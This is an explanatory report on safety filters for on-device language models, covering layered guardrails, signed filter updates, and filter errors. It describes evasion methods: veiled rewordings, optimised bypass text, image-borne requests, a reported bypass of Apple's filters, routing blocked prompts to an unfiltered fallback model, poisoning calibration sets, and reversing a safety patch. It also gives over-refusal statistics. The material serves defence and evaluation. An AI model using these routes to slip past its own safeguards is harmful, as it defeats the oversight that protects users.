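Apple describes its guardrails as "a base level of safety" and leaves developers to handle the risks specific to their apps. The developer licence also requires anyone who uses the framework to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and "maintain reasonable guardrails" that support them, though the clause doesn't define "reasonable".

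Apple's talk illustrates the division with an app that invents bagel flavours. A recipe with nuts contains nothing hateful or violent for a general filter to block, but it could seriously harm someone with an allergy. The guardrails have no information about who will eat the bagel, but the developer knows that people may follow the recipe and can display an allergy warning or let users exclude ingredients.

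Apple compares its recommended layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Suppose the platform's filter misses 20% of harmful requests and the app's own check misses 30%. If the mistakes are independent, only 6% of harmful requests get past both. But both may miss an unusual paraphrase, and if the app's check misses everything the platform's filter misses, 20% still get through. A second check is therefore most useful if it looks for something different, such as allergens.

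The developer also has to test the whole feature. Apple recommends collecting ordinary prompts and prompts likely to cause safety problems, running them through the app automatically, and checking what happens when a guardrail blocks one. The developer can repeat the tests whenever Apple updates the model.

The platform can also limit what a developer does with a filter's results. Apple has a separate framework that detects nudity and gore in pictures and videos, and its licence forbids apps from sending the results off the device. This protects users' privacy, but it also stops developers from collecting the results to see how often the filter flags something.

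### Apps that bring their own model

An app that bundles an open-weight model has no built-in minimum of filtering, so the developer must supply every check. iOS 27 makes this easier to overlook. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, the Foundation Models framework can now work with any language model that has a compatible connector, including other local models. The rest of the app's code can stay almost the same, but the guardrail setting in Apple's documentation is for Apple's own model. The licence's duty to maintain guardrails, however, covers any model an app reaches through the framework.

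A fallback model can remove the platform's protection entirely. In the forum thread about restrictive guardrails, the developer of an app for personal content considered sending text to a downloaded model whenever Apple's guardrails returned an error. The app could then process a harmless journal entry about a crime, but it would also send every correctly blocked request to a model outside those guardrails, so the fallback needs its own input and output filters.

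Google recommends output classifiers that cover all of a developer's content policies, and advises developers to test ready-made classifiers against those policies. The two ready-made services it listed, Perspective API and a text moderation service, run on servers, so they can't filter an app's output when it is offline. An offline app could include one of the small guards described earlier, but its developer would also have to choose the thresholds, test the guard in each language and send out corrections.

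In return, the developer can see the score that triggered each block and set a different threshold for each feature. The filter also stays the same when the operating system changes, so the developer can test a new version of the filter before any user receives it.

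## How are safeguards updated over the air, and what can go wrong?

Developers use over-the-air updates to correct a local filter after release, sending new rules, adapters or models to devices over a network. Some devices receive the update much later than others, and an attacker may try to block it or replace it with a different file.

### What a slow update costs

Suppose a million phones run the same filter and somebody publishes a jailbreak that gets past it. If the phones install the fix after ten days on average, the total exposure is

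1,000,000 devices × 10 days = 10 million device-days

If the filter ran on a server and the provider fixed it within an hour, the exposure would be about 42,000 device-days, or 240 times less.

A few slow devices can account for most of the total exposure. If 90% of the phones take two days to update and the other 10% take 82 days, the average is ten days, but the slow 10% contribute 82% of the exposure.

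An update to a filter that ships inside an app plausibly takes ten days on average to reach a phone. *The On-Device LLM Problem Nobody Talks About*, an April 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, puts the reach of typical app updates at 50% of users within a week and 80% within a month, though it cites no source. On those figures, the average delay would be about eight days even if half the phones updated immediately, the next 30% after exactly a week and the rest after exactly a month.

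If an app fetches its rules separately and every phone checks for a new rule file once a day, the average delay is about 12 hours and the exposure falls to 500,000 device-days. Device-days measure the opportunity for harm rather than actual harm, since an unused phone counts as much as one in constant use.

### Choosing what to send

Small files are easier to send often. The sizes below are for the filters described earlier, except for the learned prefix, which the next part explains.

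| Update | Size | Can a person inspect it? | How can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule file, 1,000 phrases | 20 KB | Yes, line by line | Send a file without the faulty rule |
| Learned prefix | About 0.5 MB | Only by testing it | Tell the app to stop using it |
| Adapter (LoRA-Guard) | 6 MB | Only by testing it | Tell the app to switch it off |
| Small classifier (LiteLMGuard) | 60 MB | Only by testing it | Restore another version |
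| Guard model (Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4) | 440 MB | Only by testing it | Restore another version |

Sending the rule file to a million phones takes 20 gigabytes of traffic, while sending the guard model takes 440 terabytes. The rule file is also much easier to review. A reviewer can object to a new line that allows every prompt containing "for my new bike", but nobody can tell from an adapter's three million numbers which prompts it will let through.

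According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, the browser can apply new LoRA adapter weights to the copy of Gemini Nano already on the computer, but each new version of the base model needs its own set. Chrome downloads each new base model in full rather than only the differences from the old one, because the weights can differ a lot between versions and applying the changes to such a large file can be slow.

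Chrome also has a classifier for unsafe text. The format in Chromium's *text_safety_model_metadata.proto* stores each feature's safety settings together with that classifier. This is sensible because a new classifier could behave badly with settings chosen for the old one.

One model can also serve many policies. Fozdar (2025) says in *Introducing DynamoGuard On-Device Guardrails* that DynamoGuard, a commercial filter, can use a purpose-trained model to run over 100 policy checks on a device, with delays under 55 milliseconds. The method is proprietary, and the announcement gives no error rates.

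### Small patches for a model already on the device

A developer can also patch the chat model itself, without changing its weights, by adding a learned prefix. This is a short series of number lists that the software places before the user's prompt, where the numbers for ordinary words would go. The prefix doesn't spell out readable text.

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-token prefix trained in two stages. The first stage adjusted the prefix until the model imitated a safer model's answers, and the second adjusted it further so that the model favoured those answers over its own original ones. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix had about 200,000 parameters, or 0.4 megabytes at 16 bits. It reduced a toxicity score by 69% and added 2.5% overhead to running the model. A LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters reduced the score by 73% but added 24%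 overhead.

Patches for different problems are hard to combine. The same researchers trained one prefix against toxic language and another against gender bias. The toxicity prefix lowered the toxic rate from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two prefixes brought it back to 100%. The best compromise was to train the toxicity prefix further against bias while mixing in old toxicity examples. This nearly eliminated bias by one measure, but the toxic rate rose to 58%. A developer who patches one problem therefore has to retest for all the earlier ones.

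A prefix can even replace a guard model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3-1B to classify a chat model's answers during training. It trained 100 prefix vectors to preserve the answers labeled safe and replace the others with a standard refusal. On 4-bit models with one to three billion parameters, the vectors added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation. The paper reports that a model with the prefix was as safe as the model and guard together. A larger Llama Guard graded the results, so the tests could miss unsafe answers that both guards fail to detect. An app that removes its guard also loses the guard's score, which it could have used to log a block or adjust a threshold.

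Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, made a patch without any training. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model that refuses well and subtracted the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. This gave a direction **v**, which they scaled to a length of 1. The patch then changes a weight table *W* by

Δ*W* = *λ* **v**(**v**<sup>T</sup>*W*)

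With *λ* = 0.2, the part of the table's output that points along **v** grows by 20%, and the rest stays the same.

The same patch works on many models with a common ancestor. Han and Takahashi tested eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, most of which other people had retrained for new tasks. On average, these had lost 4.9 points on a 100-point safety score, and the patch added about 8.5. Safety also improved in relatives of Qwen3-1.7B, but unnecessary refusals rose more and general ability fell more. The test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to make the patch, and Han and Takahashi make no claim about attackers who adapt to it. The patch could also help an attacker, because subtracting Δ*W* instead of adding it weakens the same safety direction.

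Developers can also patch a guard. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a 137-million-parameter guard that learns newly detected jailbreaks through a LoRA adapter. *LiSA* (2026) describes how to improve a fixed guard without retraining, by organising occasional user reports into a structure the guard can reuse. In both cases, a person or system must first detect the attack, which is difficult when prompts never leave the phone.

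### From a fix to a running filter

Suppose a developer wants to add the rule against the phrase "without a key" from the burglary example. Writing the rule takes a minute, and most of the work comes afterwards.

The developer builds a pack that contains the rule file and everything that must match it, such as thresholds and adapters. tianpan.co recommends giving the whole pack a single version number. A manifest, a short description for the device's software, lists the files and their hashes. A hash is a fingerprint of a file, often 32 bytes long, that changes if even one character of the file changes.

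The developer then tests the pack with the exact model build that the phones run. The tests must include harmless prompts too, such as requests from people locked out of their own homes. The developer has to repeat the tests when the chat model changes, even if the filter stays the same.

Updating a model can make an unchanged safeguard flag more harmless prompts. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set activation probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with updated versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the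 same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

The developer can fix this by scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. But an attacker who can edit the stored set can use this step to raise the threshold, so that the probe misses more harmful prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. Shire and Kim filled 1% of the set with harmful prompts that scored very high, which took the top places and pushed the threshold up. The probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

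After testing, the developer signs the manifest with a private key. Each phone holds a matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, lets a developer require signatures from several keys, so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge an update. It also bars automated online systems from holding the keys that phones ultimately rely on to verify files.

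A staged release limits the damage from a bad rule. If the update goes to 1% of a million phones first, a rule that blocks harmless requests affects 10,000 people instead of a million. But holding the other phones back for two days adds about two million device-days of exposure to the threats the update is meant to block, which may be too much when a jailbreak is already spreading. If the phones send no reports, the developer also learns little during the wait.

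Each phone verifies the pack before using it. The phone should store the new pack beside the old one and switch over only when the new one is complete, so that a flat battery during the update doesn't leave the phone without a filter. It also has to load the same files it verified. *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz), which sets out what an update manifest for small connected devices should contain, describes an attack that replaces the files between verification and use.

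If the new rule causes trouble, the developer has to sign the old rules under a higher version number, because a secure phone rejects older versions. If version 8 is faulty, for example, version 9 can contain the same rules as version 7.

### What each check prevents

A signature proves who approved a pack, but a phone needs other checks to tell whether the pack is current and suitable.

| Check | What it prevents | What it depends on |
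|---|---|---|
| Signature | Installing a pack from a stranger | The private key staying secret |
| File hash | Installing a file that somebody changed after signing | A signature that covers the hash |
| Rising sequence number | Returning to an older pack with a known gap | A stored number that an attacker can't reset |
| Expiry date | Accepting an outdated pack as current | A reliable clock |
| Revocation list | Accepting packs signed with a key the developer has withdrawn | The list reaching the phone |
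| Compatibility check | Installing a genuine pack made for another model or device | Exact version labels |

The sequence number and the expiry date both protect against old updates, but a phone that has been offline for months needs the two together. Suppose it has version 5 of a filter, the latest is version 9, and version 7 has a known gap. If an attacker sends version 7, the phone accepts it unless it has expired, because the signature is genuine and the number is higher than 5. Moran and colleagues therefore list this as a separate threat.

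Attackers can also mix files from different releases, such as a new threshold with an old probe. The Update Framework counters this with a signed snapshot that lists the versions that belong together. An automated process regularly signs a short, dated statement that identifies the current snapshot. Somebody who controls the network can still block an update, but when fresh statements stop arriving, the phone's software can detect that something is wrong instead of treating the phone as up to date.

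A programming error can make a correct design fail. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements The Update Framework. Go-tuf was supposed to compare each new version number with the previous one, but for several kinds of file it compared the new number with zero, so the check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed the flaw.

### The Raspberry Pi experiment

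In October 2026, two researchers tested these checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, ran a language model on the board with no network access. The model answered questions from a signed pack of 950 text passages. They then offered the board one valid new pack and nine attack packs:

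| Attack pack | Signature and hashes only | With the other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version sent again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Made for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
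| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Changed passage | Rejected | Rejected |
| Search index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The fuller set of checks also accepted the valid pack. Its median time was 4.55 milliseconds, compared with 4.53 for checking signatures and hashes alone, so saving time is not a good reason to leave out the other checks.

The researchers' first version contained a bug. It accepted a signature from any key stored on the board, including the revoked one, but checked the revocation list only for the key named on the pack's label. A pack signed with the revoked key could get through by naming the current key. The researchers fixed the bug and repeated the tests, and the table shows the corrected results.

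The checks can't detect harmful contents in a properly signed pack. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis picked 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each, added them to the pack and signed it with the proper key. The pack passed every pack check. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to the remaining one. Further checks on the answers caught only one of the 14 planted ones.

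These packs contained reference documents, but the results for old versions, expiry dates and revoked keys should also apply to safety rules, because those checks don't depend on what the files are for. A large guard model would take longer than the 4.5 milliseconds, since the device has to read the whole file to compute its hash. At an assumed 500 megabytes per second, a 440-megabyte guard would take nearly a second, which is still acceptable for an occasional update.

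The fall from 30 to 0 doesn't predict how well an attack on a filter would work. A poisoned filter could still be just as hard for the device to detect. Someone with access to the developer's build system could add a rule that always allows a certain phrase, or train an adapter to ignore it, and the developer would sign the result. A second person can spot the bad rule by reading the changes. The adapter is harder to defend against because an attacker can choose a phrase that isn't in the developer's tests, so it makes sense to limit who can change the training data or build the pack.

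### Devices that are rarely online

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide deployments into five levels of connectivity:

| Level | Connection | How updates arrive |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Constant, with some or all of the AI in the cloud | Continuously, from the provider |
| C1 | Cloud within reach, but the model runs locally | Through frequent synchronisation |
| C2 | Works offline and connects from time to time | At scheduled times |
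| C3 | No routine two-way connection | Through approved storage devices or one-way links |
| C4 | No physical connection to outside networks | By hand, under strict procedures |

A phone with a local model is usually C1 or C2, depending on whether the app falls back to the cloud. A tablet in a ship's engine room might be C3.

A device with a brief, slow connection should fetch the revocation list and rules first. At 10 kilobytes per second, a 20-kilobyte rule file takes two seconds, while a 440-megabyte guard takes about 12 hours. A signed pack can also arrive on a memory stick or from another phone, because the device checks the pack's signature and doesn't need to trust whoever delivered it.

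Expiry dates are harder to enforce offline because the device may not have a reliable clock. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point out that sequence numbers still stop a device from going back to an older pack, but the device can't use them to detect that someone is withholding newer ones. Moran and colleagues suggest showing the expiry date to the user, who usually knows the current date, though this doesn't help if the user is the attacker.

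### When a safeguard expires

The Update Framework's *Security* includes the principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it. That is a good reason to refuse to install an expired pack, but it doesn't specify what a device should do when the filter it already uses expires. The specification lets the developer decide how to respond to such problems.

If a filter expires before the app can update it, the app could stop the model, run it without a filter or keep using the old filter. Running without a filter is the worst choice, because anyone who could block updates would eventually get an unfiltered model. Stopping the model would let the same person disable it, and a ship's crew, for example, could lose their assistant when they have no other help. An expired filter still catches everything it caught the day before, so most apps should keep it running, tell the user it is out of date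 and keep trying to update.

Some features need a stricter policy. An app could turn off advice on medicine doses after a month without an update but continue to summarise emails. Chrome's code makes a similar distinction between features when safeguards are missing. Chromium's *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* moved the text safety check from one global setting to the settings for each feature.

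If a signing key is revoked, the installed pack could be the attacker's. The app should then return to a pack signed with a key it still trusts, such as the pack that came with the app, even if it is older. To allow this, the app needs a built-in exception to its rule against older versions, and only a signed revocation notice should trigger it.

Developers also have to plan for the end of support. Moran and colleagues advise against putting an expiry date on the last valid firmware if a company is going to stop issuing updates. The same advice makes sense for the last version of a filter, since people may keep using a local model for years after its developer stops supporting it.

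## What do local filters miss, and what do they block by mistake?

Prompts to a local model stay on the device, so its developer has to find most of the filter's gaps by testing. Published tests show where to look first, but most ran guard models at full precision on data-centre chips, so a compressed copy on a phone could perform worse.

### Languages other than English

Fedorov and colleagues did test a compressed guard, Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, in nine languages. They compared it with the uncompressed 1B version and with a guard of eight billion parameters:

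| Language | F1, compressed 1B | F1, uncompressed 1B | F1, 8B | False positives, compressed 1B | False positives, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| French | 0.873 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 7.2% | 3.6% |
| German | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.877 | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| Spanish | 0.855 | 0.840 | 0.875 | 8.4% | 2.3% |
| Portuguese | 0.844 | 0.798 | 0.860 | 11.2% | 6.0% |
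| Hindi | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.871 | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| Vietnamese | 0.825 | 0.819 | 0.890 | 13.0% | 3.4% |
| Indonesian | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.915 | 12.1% | 4.8% |

The compressed guard had its lowest F1 in Hindi and its highest false positive rate in German. Its F1 equalled or beat that of the uncompressed 1B version in four of the eight non-English languages (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese), although the paper's text says five. In French, compression raised the false positive rate from 1.2% to 7.2%.

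Newer guards vary less between languages. Singh and colleagues tested Nemotron 3.5 on PolyGuard, a multilingual set of prompts, and measured an F1 of 0.846 in English, 0.807 in Hindi and 0.781 in Thai, the lowest score among twelve languages. The gap between English and Hindi is about a third of Llama Guard's, though the two gaps come from different tests.

Nemotron is too large for most phones, but much smaller guards also do well on the PolyGuard prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.861 for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 0.83 for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 0.85 for the eight-billion-parameter version.

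A filter's setting can matter far more than its size. On RTP-LX, another multilingual test, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 0.755 for the smallest Qwen3Guard in its strict setting but only 0.417 in its loose one. On PolyGuard, the same switch changed F1 by less than 0.03. A developer who picks the loose setting to reduce false alarms in English should therefore check how it performs in every other language the app supports.

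The PolyGuard prompts are translations from English. They test how well a guard handles Hindi text, but they may not reflect what people in India ask for or how they phrase it.

### Local slang

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in Chinese, Malay and Tamil words and local slang. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared moderation systems on a set of Singlish texts. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 0.552, the best commercial service had 0.696, and the researchers' own classifier, LionGuard 2, had 0.881.

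The training data explains most of the difference. The researchers' classifier had an average F1 of 0.803 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, and 0.453 when trained only on public English data. Llama Guard 3 8B improved from 0.552 to 0.898 on the Singlish set after extra training on local text. However, LionGuard 2 also had the advantage of a policy written for Singapore, while the other systems' categories had to be matched to it afterwards. In Tamil, which its training data barely covered, it scored 0.666, behind Llama Guard 4 and Google's service.

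LionGuard 2's classifier is only 3.2 megabytes, small enough for a phone, but it depends on an OpenAI model on a server to convert text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. When the researchers replaced that model with an open one of 0.6 billion parameters, which a phone could run, F1 on Singlish fell to 0.614. An offline app would therefore lose most of LionGuard 2's advantage.

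### Facts the filter doesn't have

Suppose a user asks a model to write a post saying that a named councillor was convicted of fraud last week. The post is news if the conviction happened but may be defamatory if it didn't. The wording is the same in both cases, so a local filter can't distinguish them without information about the conviction.

Fedorov and colleagues warn that filtering for defamation, intellectual property and elections may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and they recommend more complex systems for apps where these harms matter a lot. They give no error rates for the three categories, so their paper doesn't show how often the filter gets them wrong. A larger guard model would contain more facts, but it would also lack any from after its training.

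Filters can also perform poorly on specialist subjects. *PGuard* reports that the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.951 on the biology prompts in SOSBench, a set of hazardous science requests. Its F1 was only 0.085 on the biology questions in WMDP, a set of exam-style questions about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and 0.156 on WMDP's computer security questions.

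WMDP questions read like coursework, and most people who ask them are probably students. The low score partly reflects disagreement about which questions a guard should flag, because one that flagged every question like these would be useless in a biology class.

### Implied intent

People can ask for the same harmful thing bluntly or politely. In the burglary example, someone might ask outright how to break into a house unnoticed, or disguise the request by asking for a list of overlooked entry points for a residents' security review.

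Zhao and colleagues measured how much a request's wording matters. They extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources and, for each rule, wrote a blunt request that broke it. They then rewrote the requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with the same intent. Each set also contained harmless requests on the same subjects.

| Guard | Recall, blunt | Recall, veiled | False positives, blunt set | False positives, veiled set |
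|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 48% | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 46% | 47% | 46% | 45% |
| BabelGuard, 1.5 billion | 83% | 57% | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |

Both versions of Qwen3Guard missed nearly all prohibited requests that were worded politely. Some of the rules come from AI laws and go beyond a typical content policy, which helps explain the models' low recall on blunt requests but not the further drop on polite ones. BabelGuard, the researchers' own model, did better partly because it was trained on data made in the same way as the test data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with each prompt. Human reviewers agreed with the test labels 81.6% of the time on average, so small differences in scores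 mean little.

The 1B Llama Guard did no better than chance, flagging harmful and harmless prompts at the same rate. Elesedy and colleagues measured a false positive rate of only 3% for an uncompressed guard of this size on other data, so a fault in the test set-up may explain the result.

An experiment on Qwen3Guard's activations suggests why veiled requests get through. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the average change in the guard's activations from mild to blunt wordings of the same requests. Adding this change to the activations for a request could turn a "safe" verdict into an "unsafe" one. A change calculated from harmless prompts had nearly the same effect, so the guard was apparently reacting to bluntness as well as harm. The experiment covered only one guard and one kind of intervention.

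*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about five moderation systems, including two multilingual guards. It argues that filters should look for harmful behaviour, such as pressuring someone, because behaviour varies less between languages than vocabulary does. The paper doesn't test this proposal because the necessary test sets don't exist yet.

### Harm spread over several turns

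Longer conversations give an attacker more chances. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 chat models that accept pictures on 10,000 samples with conversations of different lengths, and found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful turns rose. These results reflect the models' own refusals, so they don't show how well a filter would work.

Results for guards depend heavily on the model. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.997 for the smallest Qwen3Guard on conversations written by people, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3-1B. A small guard can therefore recognise at least some harm that builds up over several messages.

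A score of 0.997 also suggests that the conversations were fairly easy to tell apart. AUROC doesn't show when a guard flags an attack, and flagging it after the chat model has given the dangerous answer is too late.

### Long inputs

When someone asks a model about a document, the app puts the document and the question into one prompt. Harmless text in the document can change how a filter classifies the question.

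In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. Five guard models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the requests. When the models judged answers instead of requests, adding the passages changed 8.4% of the verdicts.

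A single added passage produced most of the effect, and ten were only slightly worse, so length was not the main cause. Neither giving the guards instructions on how to treat the added text nor allowing two of them more time to reason helped much.

The smallest guard in this study had eight billion parameters, so the size of the effect on a guard small enough to run on a phone is unknown. Checking the question and the document separately makes sense, though it adds a second check.

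### Deliberate disguise

Text can also be disguised by accident, since people on phones make a lot of typing mistakes. Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to their Singlish texts. F1 fell from 0.640 to 0.522 for OpenAI's moderation service but only from 0.871 to 0.856 for LionGuard 2. Filters therefore vary a lot in how well they handle typing mistakes, and a developer can easily test this by adding misspellings to an existing test set.

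A text filter cannot detect a harmful request that arrives as a picture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests sent as pictures, because the software discarded each picture before running the guard. Both guards could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when the prompts were text. An app that adds picture input to its chat model therefore needs a guard that also accepts pictures.

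Attackers can also search for wording that gets past a particular guard. Zhao and colleagues added text optimised to do this to their veiled requests. BabelGuard's 1.5-billion-parameter version caught 52% of them, down from 57% without the added text. The smallest Qwen3Guard caught 6%, about the same as before, because it already missed most of the politely worded requests.

Researchers from RSAC, which runs a large security conference, got past Apple's local filters in 76 of 100 trials, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack*. Apple hardened the filters in March 2026.

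### Prompts unlike the training data

As with LiteLMGuard, test prompts that resemble a guard's training data can hide these gaps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

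That comparison exaggerates the problem for some guards. The public prompts included hundreds of harmless ones, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so any guard that lets most things through would do worse on the new set. Llama Guard 3 8B, for example, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But it had caught only 21.8% of the harmful prompts across the whole test, so the new ones were no harder for it than the rest. A fairer comparison uses recall on all harmful prompts:

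| Guard | Recall, all harmful prompts | Correct, new prompts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 82.0% | 33.8% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 78.0% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 57.6% | 51.0% | 35.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 21.8% | 24.8% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 44.9% | 27.6% | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 32.2% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

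Qwen3Guard did do worse on the new harmful prompts. It caught at most 36% of them, a figure that assumes it got all ten harmless prompts wrong. Young suggests that developers may have trained some guards on the public prompts, but the new prompts also differ in style, since many present a request as business or research.

Some of the new labels are debatable. One prompt labelled as harmful is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which someone on a security course would also ask. *HaloGuard 1.0* found a similar problem in an English test set, where harmless prompts labelled as harmful made its guard appear to miss more harmful prompts than it did. Its developers used their own policy to decide which labels were wrong, so their correction isn't neutral either.

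The drop is smaller when researchers train a filter on one public collection and test it on another. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a guard with 304 million parameters had an F1 of 0.875 on the Aegis 2.0 test after training on Aegis data, and 0.821 after training on WildGuardMix instead. Public collections probably resemble one another more than they resemble new attacks, so the drop on new attacks is likely to be larger.

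Young also found that two guards, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, answered the prompt instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases, respectively. Some of these answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have blocked. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 can't do this because its output is limited to the 20 tokens it needs for a verdict.

### Are larger guards better?

In Young's test, the smaller model had the higher overall accuracy in both families. For Llama Guard, this was mainly because the 1B model flagged far more prompts of every kind, including 35.9% of harmless ones. ShieldGemma is better evidence that a smaller model can be more accurate, since the smaller version caught more harmful prompts with only slightly more false alarms. However, its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instructions it received, a larger difference than the accuracy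 gap between the two sizes.

The clearest benefit of a larger model is fewer false alarms. In all nine of Meta's languages, the 8B Llama Guard wrongly flagged at most about half as many harmless items as the compressed 1B version. On the blunt requests in *BabelSafe*, the 8B Qwen3Guard had half the false positive rate of the smallest version, with slightly lower recall. Neither version caught more than 5% of the veiled requests, so a developer who wants to catch those should look for better training data before a larger model.

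### What sets off false alarms

Trained guards, like policy rules, can wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own guard flagged none, so guards can learn to ignore such words.

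Filters can also flag harmless paperwork by mistake. Singh and colleagues measured an average false positive rate of 3.0% for Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of harmless pictures. Most of the errors came from forms and scanned pages, which can look like private information. This matters on a phone, where people often photograph a letter or form to ask what it means.

Adding safeguards also adds false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences on 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. The chat model alone refused 8% of them, and 26% went unanswered when an 8B guard was added. 56% of the prompts were stopped by at least one of six other safeguards, as were 88% of the prompts in a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

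### Reports from Apple's test versions

In 2025, developers who tried Apple's on-device model before release complained that its guardrails blocked harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, the developer of a news app reports that the guardrails rejected ordinary political coverage and any article about a death. Another developer, who was building a camping assistant, reports guardrail errors on more than half of all prompts, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent.

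The third test version blocked the question "What is the capital of France?" It also blocked the question for several other real countries the developer tried, but the model answered it for the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The developer guessed that the names of real countries had triggered a check for political subjects. The next test version answered the questions about real countries.

These reports are anecdotes, so they can't show how often Apple's guardrails made mistakes, or how often the released version does. Developers whose prompts worked had little reason to post, and nobody in the thread ran a fixed set of prompts through each version. The reports do show that harmless subjects can fail in groups, which a developer could miss by testing only a few prompts. An Apple employee apologised in the thread and said the company was working on the problem.

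### Nine catches and 839 wrongful blocks

Suppose people send 10,000 prompts to a local model and ten of them are harmful. Assume that the filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and has the 8.4% false positive rate that Fedorov and colleagues measured in English. It would catch nine of the ten harmful prompts but also block about 839 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked prompts would be harmful.

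The figure of 839 may be too high for ordinary phone use. People who build safety tests often choose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because easy prompts wouldn't show which guard is better. Most people ask a phone about recipes, homework and emails, which are much easier to recognise as harmless.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* shows how much the choice of harmless test prompts can affect the results. One text guard blocked a larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones, but the gap was 22 percentage points when the harmless prompts were deliberately difficult and 87 points when they were ordinary.

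*PGuard* gives false positive rates for the 8B Qwen3Guard on both kinds of prompt. The last column applies them to the 9,990 harmless prompts in the example:

| Harmless prompts used in the test | False positive rate | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, written to resemble harmful requests | 12.9% | 1,287 |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0.4% | 43 |
| WildChat, real chatbot conversations | 13.0% | 1,301 |

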